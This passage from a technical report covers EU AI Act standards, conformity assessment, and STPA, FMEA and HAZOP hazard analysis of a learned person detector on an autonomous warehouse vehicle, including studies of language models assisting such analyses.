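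The certificate also does not settle whether the provider meets the AI Act's management requirements. The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, and concluded that it was unsuitable. In its February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission explained that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their definition of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include losing a contract, while the Act considers only harm. A company can therefore reduce its risk in the ISO sense by buying insurance, without making workers any safer.

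The certificate still has some value to an assessor, because an organisation that holds one should have records to inspect. It becomes misleading when the organisation prints it in a brochure beside a picture of the vehicle, which suggests that the vehicle itself is certified.

### Where requirements come from

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated broad essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards. The Commission requests a standard, a European standards organisation writes it, and the Commission reviews the result and decides whether to cite it. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, writes the standards for AI. The Commission sent its first request in 2023 and a revised one in 2025.

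The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. JTC 21 put a draft out for comment in October 2025. That month, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the standards bodies' technical board adopted exceptional measures against delay. If the comment stage ended in a positive vote, a draft could be published without the usual second vote, and small groups of already active experts could finish the drafting. EN 18286 seems not to have used the shortcut, because the catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July and the standard's legal effect to 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

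The October 2025 draft unusually defines "quality" as compliance with all the requirements that the AI Act places on providers. Its clauses cover compliance strategy, data management, testing, suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. One annex covers consulting people whose fundamental rights a system may affect. A provider can build the requirements into a management system it already has. Another annex maps the draft onto ISO/IEC 42001, so organizations certified to that standard can reuse much of their work.

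CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard to Article 17. A provider that applies the standard can expect authorities to presume that its quality management system meets that article, so far as the standard covers it. The provider gains no presumption that its risk management, training data, accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity meet Articles 9 to 15, or that its product is safe.

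The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes the Act's presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. But the Commission plainly believes that a standard can also give a presumption for Article 17, since it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose. Before relying on the presumption, a careful provider will read the decision that cites a standard and the standard's Annex ZA, which matches its clauses to legal provisions.

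The other standards were less advanced in July 2026, when Luxembourg's standards portal published Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

| Subject | Document | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
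| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias; datasets | prEN 18283; prEN 18284 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |
| Robustness | No separate European entry | The international ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks is available, without a presumption |

The cybersecurity text had at least reached circulation, since iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) reproduces a Slovenian edition dated July 2026. The absence of prEN 18285 matters most to assessors, who have no agreed European framework for assessing AI systems until it appears. Scheme designers are also waiting for ISO/IEC 42007, which was in development and will give guidance on building conformity assessment schemes for AI. The insurers can start from ISO/IEC 17067, the general guide to product certification schemes, and should plan to revise their rules.

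### Requirements too general to test

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but testers cannot measure whether a level is appropriate. Under the EU's model rules for product laws, essential requirements should be precise enough to create binding obligations and to let assessors work even without a standard. By that measure, the Act relies too heavily on its standards.

The early drafts did not supply the missing precision. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them for the European Commission and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Under the reviewers' checklist, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources.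 EN 18286 fits the last criterion badly because the draft has one clause on competence and another on resources. It has them because Article 17 regulates the organisation.

Standards writers can reasonably reply that no single miss rate could suit lift doors, exam marking and face recognition, so a standard for all sectors can only tell the provider how to choose and justify a limit. The assessor then has to judge an argument instead of a measurement, and two assessors may judge it differently. The insurers can set numerical limits because their scheme covers one kind of product in one kind of place.

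### Who writes the standards

Choosing those numbers can be political, because deciding how many missed people are acceptable means deciding whose safety counts for how much. The European consumer organisation BEUC argued in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that legislators should not leave matters such as the definition of fundamental rights to standards bodies.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, took a related complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the public should know who drafts them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and meeting minutes. Under the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal who else took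 part, or on whose behalf.

The European Commission answered that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing working papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It responded to the charge that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 by saying that the work needs industry's expertise and that companies, as the main users of the standards, can reasonably take an active part. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This figure is weak evidence of balance because the Commission holds no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The "independents" may also include the consultants whose clients the complainant wanted identified. The Commission's case is better supported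 by the fact that a small-business organisation chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the matter in an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She noted that the court had ruled on access to finished standards but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She credited the Commission with concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and with "meaningful substantive review" of their work. She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness and suggested ways to do so. Her office publicised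 the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The finding clears the Commission's conduct, but it does not show that the drafting was balanced, which outsiders still cannot check. According to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the current one. Without waiting for it, the insurers can publish who sits on their own rule-writing committee, who employs each member, and why the committee chose each limit.

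### Assessors paid by those they assess

The best-known failure of outside certification in Europe involved silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The German notified body TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system from 1997. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and hundreds of thousands of women received its products. French government inspectors discovered the substitution in 2010.

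A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. According to the court's 2017 judgment, the notified body visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined its business records or had the implants inspected. The court held that the law at the time imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine business records or inspect devices. A notified body had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it, as PIP had deceived the regulators. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

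The fraud lasted because PIP controlled what the assessors saw. EU medical device law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on a sample of the devices. A warehouse vehicle supplier could make a similar substitution by installing model weights that nobody assessed. The insurers' assessors should therefore arrive without notice at customers' sites, copy the software from working vehicles and compare its digital fingerprint with that of the certified version. They should also compare invoices with the technical file. If the file describes 200,000 labelled images and the labelling firm billed for 50,000, they should ask for an explanation. These checks can detect substitution, but the trials are needed to find weaknesses that were in the certified detector from the start.

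Assessors paid by the providers they assess have a reason to overlook problems, because both sides know the provider can move to a more lenient body. The usual safeguard cited is that a certifier depends on its reputation and can lose its accreditation, but this did not prevent the breast implant maker PIP from keeping its certificate for over a decade. The AI Act makes shopping around harder, because applicants must declare that they have not applied to another notified body for the same assessment, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals.

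A scheme owner can go further. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues studied the auditors who measure factories' pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their own auditor as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Because the researchers made several changes together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the payment rule. The insurers could copy all of these changes by collecting fees from providers, choosing the assessor themselves and repeating a share of the trials.

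### Scarce expertise and late designation

An assessor of the warehouse vehicle has to understand machine safety, statistics and the training of neural networks. Few people know all three, and AI companies compete to hire them. A certifier can instead assemble a team or hire outside specialists. The Act permits notified bodies to subcontract but requires them to have enough competence in-house to evaluate the subcontractor's work. If a body repeats a specialist's conclusion in its report and never questions a test, that suggests it lacks this competence.

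Designation also takes time. A body applies to its national authority, normally with an accreditation certificate, and the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They then have two weeks to object, or two months if the body has no certificate. Accreditation is the slow part, because accreditors first need to know which standards to assess bodies against. European Accreditation added machinery to its completed list of preferred standards only in its May 2026 update, eight months before the Machinery Regulation applies.

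In 2023 EU legislators extended the deadlines in the new medical device law, partly because there were too few notified bodies to handle the certificates. AI products could face the same shortage. Postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules has given providers of lifts, toys and biometric systems more time, but the warehouse vehicle still needs a notified body from January 2027 on the broad reading of "self-evolving". Its provider should look up candidate bodies in the Commission's public database now and confirm that their designation covers learned safety components in machinery, because a certificate from a body without that designation would have no legal effect.

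## Hazard analysis of the control structure (STPA)

Any competent assessor of the warehouse vehicle will ask how its provider worked out what could go wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identifies hazards by examining how people and devices control the system. It produces safety requirements that an assessor can trace to the harms they should prevent, but it does not estimate how likely those harms are.

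### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older hazard analysis methods mostly divide a system into parts, ask how each part could fail, and combine the answers. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) points out that this works only if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone. One of its counterexamples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, so the engines cut out 40 metres above the surface.

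In another case, from 2012, a Tupolev airliner landing in a crosswind in Moscow touched down so softly that the switches on its wheels did not register the landing. As a result, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed and raised engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into an embankment.

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory that attributes accidents to inadequate control. A controller, which may be a person or a device, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses each command using a model of the process's current state, which for a person is a mental model. Harm can follow if a part breaks, but also if the model is wrong, if feedback is late or missing, or if two controllers give conflicting commands. Leveson (2004)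 argued in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* that theories built on failure events have trouble accounting for software errors, complex human decisions and organisational problems.

The theory suits learned components because their worst errors often involve no malfunction. When the vehicle's detector misses a crouching worker, the camera, the computer and the weights work as they do on every other image, so an engineer searching for a failed part will find none. STPA treats the miss as wrong feedback to the vehicle's controller, and the analyst asks what the controller will then do and who else could have noticed. This analysis does not require knowing why the network missed the worker, so it also cannot predict which postures the detector will miss.

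### Losses and hazards

The analysts first list the losses that a stakeholder would find unacceptable. For the warehouse, these might be injury or death (L1), damage to goods or equipment (L2), and a halt in deliveries (L3). The analysts then identify the hazards, in the narrower sense of dangerous states of the whole system, and restate each one as a constraint that the system must meet.

| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
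|---|---|---|
| H1: The vehicle moves towards a person with too little distance left to stop | L1 | It must keep at least its stopping distance from anyone in its path |
| H2: The vehicle comes too close to shelving or another vehicle | L1, L2, L3 | It must keep a set clearance from fixed objects and vehicles |
| H3: The vehicle blocks an escape route | L1 | Escape routes must stay clear |
| H4: The load leaves the pallet | L1, L2 | The load must stay in place under full braking |

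Beginners often write "the detector fails" as a hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise against this because it names one cause, and analysts who start from it tend to overlook the others. "The vehicle drives where people walk" is also wrong, since the vehicle has to do that to be useful. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten hazards at this level. They also suggest constraints for when a hazard has occurred. For example, if someone is already inside the stopping distance, the vehicle must brake fully and sound its horn.

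### The control diagram

Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands as downward arrows and feedback as upward ones. In the warehouse diagram, the motor and brakes are at the bottom. The vehicle controller is above them. It is conventional software that commands driving and braking, and it receives feedback from the wheels and the learned detector. The laser scanner is a second controller at the same level, because it can apply the brakes on its own.

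The floor supervisor is above both. The supervisor sets speed limits, restarts stopped vehicles and takes vehicles out of service, and sees alerts on a screen. The team that retrains the detector is also above the vehicle controller. The team sends new weights to the fleet and gets back images the vehicles have saved.

Drawing the diagram can by itself reveal a fault. Suppose each vehicle saves an image only when its detector reports a person. The retraining team then never sees the people the detector missed, so it has no feedback on the error that matters most. The provider can fix this by having vehicles also save an image whenever the scanner brakes the vehicle but the detector has reported nobody.

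An arrow shows only that a route exists for a command or a report. The next two steps cover whether anyone obeys the command or sends the report in time.

### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. It can take four forms: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Analysts check every command in the diagram for all four forms. For each unsafe control action they find, they must record the controller, the command, the form, the context and the hazard. Context matters most because the same command, such as braking, can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

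| No. | Form | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not given | Vehicle controller does not brake when a person is within 2 metres in its path | H1 | The vehicle must brake if either the detector or the scanner reports something ahead |
| 2 | Given | Vehicle controller brakes fully with a loose load | H4 | The vehicle must not set off until its load is secure |
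| 3 | Too late | Vehicle controller brakes when too little distance remains | H1 | Detection and computing must take at most 0.3 seconds, and the controller must brake if a result is overdue |
| 4 | Stopped too soon | Vehicle controller releases the brakes when a person crouches out of the camera's view but stays in the path | H1 | The vehicle must wait until detector and scanner have both shown a clear path for 3 seconds |
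| 5 | Continued too long | Vehicle controller keeps the brakes on across an escape route during a fire alarm | H3 | Staff must be able to release the brakes and push the vehicle aside |
| 6 | Given | Supervisor restarts a vehicle while someone is reaching in front of it | H1 | The restart button must be on the vehicle, in sight of its path |
| 7 | Not given | Supervisor does not stop the fleet when the light falls below 100 lux | H1 | The vehicle must measure the light and stop itself below 100 lux |
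| 8 | Too early | Retraining team installs new weights before testing them on people the old version detected | H1 | New weights must pass every earlier test before release |
| 9 | Not given | Retraining team does not update or withdraw the detector when staff change uniform | H1 | The warehouse must send new clothing for testing before staff wear it |

Four of the nine entries concern people who never touch the brakes. An analysis limited to the vehicle would have missed them all.

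### Loss scenarios

In the last step, the analysts ask why each unsafe control action might happen and how a safe command might be given but have no effect. In one scenario for the first row, a worker kneels on the bottom shelf to read a label and leans out into the aisle. The scanner sweeps a flat plane at ankle height and registers nothing. The camera captures a bent back without legs, a view missing from the training images, and the detector reports a clear path. The scanner is working as specified, and the detector may still be within its permitted miss rate. A second scanner at chest height would help, but printing the labels at eye level would be better because nobody would need to kneel to read them.

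In the other kind of scenario, the controller brakes in time, but the vehicle slides because a leaking roof has wet the floor. The product description limited the vehicle to dry aisles, so the analysts have to decide who or what will detect a wet aisle.

According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), analysts studying human controllers commonly look for poor feedback, a mistaken mental model of the system, and errors in procedures or other outside information. All three could affect the supervisor. Suppose loose plastic wrap triggers the scanner ten times a shift. The supervisor starts to assume that plastic caused every stop and restarts vehicles without looking. Drivers of other trucks also complain about false stops by the detector, so the retraining team raises the detector's threshold for reporting a person. The detector now gives fewer false alarms but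 misses more people. The scanner stops vehicles for some of those people, and the supervisor assumes that plastic caused those stops too.

Everyone in this story responds sensibly to the information they have, so most of the remedies involve improving that information. Each alert should include a picture and identify the device that stopped the vehicle. Whenever the team sees a count of false alarms, it should also see a count of missed people.

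### When the controller itself is learned

In the warehouse, conventional software gives the commands and the learned component only supplies feedback, so ordinary STPA works with little change. It works less well when the controller is a trained network. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent maps observations directly to actions, with no separate modules for an analyst to draw. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to such agents.

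The analysts keep the first step of STPA, which identifies losses and hazards, but replace the control diagram with a list of subtasks. They divide the mission into these subtasks using its phases in time, groups of situations in which the network behaves similarly, and expert judgement. They still train the network on the whole mission at once and separate the subtasks only for evaluation. For each subtask as a whole, they define unsafe control actions, such as avoiding an obstacle too late or with too little force.

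The biggest change is that the analysts find the loss scenarios by experiment. They run the agent in simulation, gradually adding disturbances such as sensor noise, a partly blocked view, slow motors or wind, and look for the conditions in which it starts to fail. The results lead to limits on where the agent may operate and changes in its training, and then the cycle starts again.

The case study was a simulated drone that delivered packages in a forest and had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. After 20 million training steps, the drone was tested on flying past a tree. It succeeded in every run in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees in still air, the rate was 90%. The paper attributes the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too strong or too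 weak.

The results of Senczyszyn and colleagues do not support their conclusion that the agent was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. Even in still air with a single tree, where every run succeeded, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre limit allowed. The samples were also small, with 20 runs in the baseline test. An agent that fails one run in ten has a 12% chance of completing 20 without a failure.

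The researchers then added training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close, but left the retraining results to later work. The study shows that the method can locate a weakness, but does not show whether the cycle removes it. The researchers also acknowledge that this kind of search can miss rare cases and that a simulation may not include every real-world failure mode.

The warehouse provider can still borrow the experiments. It could dim the images, hide part of each person or delay the camera feed by a few frames, and repeat the tests separately for when the vehicle is approaching, waiting and restarting. A detector that performs well while the vehicle approaches people may do badly at restart, when they are very close to the camera.

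### Adding data, training and users to the diagram

The warehouse diagram includes the retraining team, but analysts have often left such people out. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA or its underlying theory to systems with learned parts, and classifies only two as modelling both development and operation. An analysis that omits development misses the decisions that determine most of what a learned component does.

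DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA by Qi and colleagues, adds control loops for preparing data, training, evaluation and deployment. A study of a learned emergency brake for cars used it to identify unsafe control actions by developers, such as designing an incomplete reward. DeepSTPA also looks for causes in each layer of the network, such as a filter that extracts too little detail from an image. In their own assessment, Qi and colleagues rated DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but slower and more complex.

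Analysing the development loops is probably worth the effort for the warehouse, since a manager can prevent a rushed labelling job. The case for analysing the layers is weaker, because nobody commands a layer while the vehicle is running, and a test of the whole detector would reveal the same loss of detail.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) extended the analysis to users. It covered a clinical prediction system in three scopes: collecting the data, developing the model and using it in care. The lead analyst worked from published articles and conversations with two of the system's developers. The clinical use was not fully developed, so the analysis assumed a simulated version and could not capture habits that clinicians form only after months with a tool.

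*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) analyzes a chatbot that recommends hiking trails and treats data scientists as controllers whose control action is to change the model. One unsafe control action is upgrading to a new model version without checking its effects, possibly because the data scientists trust its general improvements. The team had added a monitoring dashboard as a remedy, but the analysis showed that nothing ensured anybody would look at it.

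### Language models as assistants

Hong and colleagues had a language model do much of the listing. For the trail chatbot, it helped produce 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for less than two dollars. It then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Producing so many hazards led to some loss of quality. For example, one of the 50 is the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing remedy rather than a dangerous state. Listing missing remedies as hazards tends to lead the analysis to those same remedies.

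Early tests of large language models in hazard analysis gave mixed results. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) tested the idea on a simple water heater and had two experienced analysts judge the answers. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most about half of the outputs were correct in two earlier evaluations.

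How well a language model performs STPA depends heavily on how people use it. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's analyses of a car's emergency brake and an electricity management system with published analyses by human experts. When asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the experts had found. When taken through the steps one at a time, it found all of the experts' unsafe control actions and more. It did best when experts reviewed each answer before asking the next question, which also took the most time and skill.

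Prompts built around the parts of an unsafe control action raised the proportion of correct answers, but they produced on average 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command than general prompts did. An analyst who judges the assistant only by its error rate may therefore choose the prompt that misses more unsafe control actions.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse an aircraft's wheel brakes, an example from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Reviewers judged 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of the 50 loss scenarios it produced to be correct and useful. The second score is suspect because the prompt included some hazards from other systems, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data. Reviewers marked all 22 scenarios about these hazards as correct and useful, although they had nothing to do with aircraft brakes. The handbook may also have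 been in the model's training data, and the test did not count what the model left out.

Omissions are a more serious problem than wrong entries, which a reviewer can see and delete. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) measured omissions in automated STPA. Asking each model repeatedly and pooling its answers raised the share of items found, but that share levelled off at around 92% for every model. If the warehouse analysis should contain 100 unsafe control actions, a tool with that coverage would miss about eight, and there is no evidence that the missed actions would be harmless.

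Software can keep an analysis from skipping a combination of controller, command and form of unsafe control action. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates a slot for each combination, which a language model must fill or explain why it does not apply. Even so, when models from five vendors analysed the same three systems, they listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The tool also cannot create slots for commands missing from the control diagram, which the model draws as well.

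Tetteh and colleagues also list faults that reviewers should expect, such as citations of standards that do not exist and constraints too vague to test. Their tool flags vague words like "adequate" and "timely". Detailed instructions about STPA raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, whereas general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

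All these tests used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the error rates are probably out of date. But no model can take into account that staff in one particular warehouse kneel on the shelves unless someone supplies that information. It makes sense for the analysts to walk the aisles and write their own list first, then use a model to look for additions.

### Labour, judgement and knowing when to stop

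The work involved in STPA grows quickly. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands can yield 80 unsafe control actions, four per command, and 320 loss scenarios, four per unsafe control action. Hong and colleagues found that this workload, together with a shortage of safety expertise, keeps the method out of most software development.

Defenders of the method reply that even a partial analysis is useful. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to the most capable general-purpose models, cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made with hindsight, which makes any method look better. Still, the warehouse provider can follow the advice to begin with the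 worst loss by analysing injuries before late deliveries.

The results also depend on who does the analysis, because a team finds unsafe control actions only for the controllers it draws. If the warehouse diagram leaves out the cleaners, the team won't consider what happens when a cleaner wipes the camera with an oily cloth. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), machine-learning practitioners who tried STPA liked the four forms but struggled to decide where the system ended and how to draw a control diagram for a model. The provider can check how much the diagram depends on the team by giving two teams the same product description and comparing their diagrams before either continues. Each team should include someone who works on the warehouse floor.

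STPA does not produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this because calculating the probability of a chain of failures assumes that the failures are random, and in their view software and people do not fail randomly. They describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had predicted that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

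The defence is weaker for a learned detector, whose miss rate testers can measure under stated conditions. The provider also has a limited budget and must choose what to fix first. VTT, a Finnish research centre, has published a guide to applying STPA to an autonomous work machine. The guide adds risk priority numbers, which are scores used to identify the most critical results. These scores help the provider order the work, but showing that the remaining risk is low enough requires numerical targets and tests.

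There is no rule for when the analysis is complete. An analyst can check that every command has an entry, or a reason for having none, under all four forms, but there is no equivalent check that the diagram contains every controller or that someone has thought of every context. A provider can reasonably stop when a second team finds no serious new scenario, but it should treat the list as provisional. After release, staff should compare every collision, near miss and unexplained stop with the recorded scenarios. If an event matches none of them, the analysts need to find out whether they missed a cause, a command or a whole controller, and reopen the analysis from there.

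## Hazard analysis of failures and deviations (FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees)

Engineers had other ways to look for hazards long before STPA. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list how each part can fail and trace the effects upward. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to what the designers intended, to find possible deviations. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. All three methods predate modern machine learning and need some adaptation to suit the warehouse detector.

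### FMEA

An FMEA is a table in which analysts list the functions of a part or the steps of a process. For each one, they record how it can go wrong, what effect that would have, what could cause it and which existing control would catch it. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) sorts the ways a function can go wrong into four types: it is lost, works only in part, goes too far, or does something unintended. The analysts then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to catch). They multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number and deal with the highest numbers first.

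FMEA works well for a brake, which has hoses, valves and pads that fail in known ways. A neural network has no such parts, and one research scientist interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* pointed out that a large model's functions are spread through its internal representation, so an analyst cannot find where one ends and the next begins. Analysts usually examine the process that produces the network instead. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) adapted the FMEA that factories use for manufacturing steps to an eleven-step process for building a learned component. Most of them work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and one works for the certifier TÜV Rheinland. Their template is pre-filled with failure modes, likely causes and known remedies. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) extends the process after experience with real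 projects.

A filled-in template saves work and helps a team cover things it might forget, but it also lets the team finish the table without thinking about its own product. If the warehouse provider's table has nothing about pallets, aisles or uniforms, someone probably copied it.

Part of the provider's table might look like this, with invented scores.

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
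|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | Nobody photographs staff in the hooded coats they wear in the cold store | Detector meets an unfamiliar input and may miss the person | 10 | 3 | 5 | 150 |
| Labelling | Labellers mark seated workers as furniture | Detector ignores seated people | 10 | 3 | 6 | 180 |
| Testing | Frames from one video end up in both the training and the test images | Tests overstate performance and the provider releases a weak detector | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
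| Operation | Detector is confident that the path is clear when a worker bends down | Only the scanner can stop the vehicle | 10 | 2 | 10 | 200 |
| Operation | Detector takes coats on hooks for people | Vehicles slow down slightly and deliveries run a little late | 3 | 9 | 8 | 216 |

A 10 for detection is appropriate for the confident error. Networks usually attach a confidence score to each answer, and a designer can make the vehicle slow down when the score is low. That control does nothing when a wrong answer has a high confidence score. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) rates a comparable failure, in a network that looks for lesions in cancer patients' scans, at 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection. Feeding the network the wrong type of scan is rated only 3 for detection, because the output would look faulty to the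 reader.

### Why multiplying the scores misleads

Anyone who works down the warehouse table by its last column will deal with the coats on hooks first, fixing a slight delay before a possible death. The scores are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as amounts. In the medical example, the lowest occurrence score means a frequency below 0.01% and the highest means one above 5%, so the frequency rises at least 500-fold while the score rises tenfold.

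A cruder mistake is to reverse the detection scale. A failure that the controls will probably fail to detect should get a high score, as Rismani and colleagues define it. But *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, an earlier study with the same lead author, prints the scale the other way round, giving 10 to the failures most likely to be detected. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, do the same with a scale from 1 to 5. On a reversed scale, the detector's confident error would score 1 for detection, and the product of its scores would drop from 200 to 20. An assessor can quickly check for this by picking a failure that everyone on site would notice and confirming that its detection score is low.

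Even on the right scale, the scores are mostly estimates. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to generate them with machine learning, including a deep-learning method that predicted faults in industrial equipment with about 95% accuracy from historical and operating data. A new detector has no such history, and a model trained on experts' past scores instead will apply their judgement more consistently than they do but also repeat their mistakes.

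It is safer to sort by severity first, then by measured frequency where available. This order puts the coats on hooks at the bottom of the provider's list. In 2019, the car industry's joint American and German handbook similarly replaced the risk priority number with a table of priorities that gives severity the most weight. No scoring rule can fill the remaining gap in the provider's FMEA table, because FMEA considers one cause at a time. No row covers a layer of dust that affects the camera and the scanner together.

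### HAZOP

HAZOP came out of the chemical industry in the 1970s. A leader and a team of about five or six specialists go through the design piece by piece. For each piece, they state what should happen, then combine each important quantity with each guide word. The eleven standard guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse", "other than", "early", "late", "before" and "after". In a chemical plant, "temperature" with "more" gives overheating, and "flow" with "reverse" gives product running backwards. The team records causes, consequences, safeguards and actions for each deviation that makes sense.

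The guide words apply to data as easily as to liquids. In the warehouse, the team could apply them to the detector's training images and to the images it receives during operation.

| Guide word | Images from the camera to the detector | Images for training |
|---|---|---|
| No | The feed freezes and the detector keeps analysing the last clear picture | There are no pictures from the night shift |
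| Less | A weak battery halves the number of images per second | There are far fewer pictures of crouching people than of walking people |
| Part of | The edge of a pallet covers the lower half of the view | Labellers mark the torso and leave out the legs |
| As well as | A polished floor adds a reflected person | The set contains thousands of near-identical frames |
| Other than | A repair swaps the front and rear cameras | Pictures come from a different model of camera |
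| Late | Each image is half a second old, and the vehicle has moved a metre since | Pictures of the new uniform arrive after release |

Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a three-level method called HILLS in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. At the system level, the team does a fairly ordinary HAZOP on hardware, software and data links. The lifecycle level covers how people collect data, label it, choose training settings and deploy the model. The innermost level covers the network's layers, or blocks of layers if the network is large. A deviation at the lifecycle or innermost level is a "latent hazard", because an error such as a wrong label causes no harm until the system acts on it.

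HILLS redefines some guide words, so that "less" means less data and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. It also adds five new guide words. "Wrong" and "incomplete" have their everyday meanings, "invalid" means that the data may conflict with other components, "incapable" means that part of the data cannot be labelled, and "perturbed" means that an attacker has altered the data.

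The case study was an underwater robot that finds a dock by camera and steers into it. At the system level, "no action" on the link from camera to classifier led to an erratic path, and one remedy was to add acoustic guidance as a second way to find the dock. At the lifecycle level, "wrong label" led to low accuracy, and one remedy was to check the labels. Inside the network, the causes of "wrong extracting" included a badly chosen filter size.

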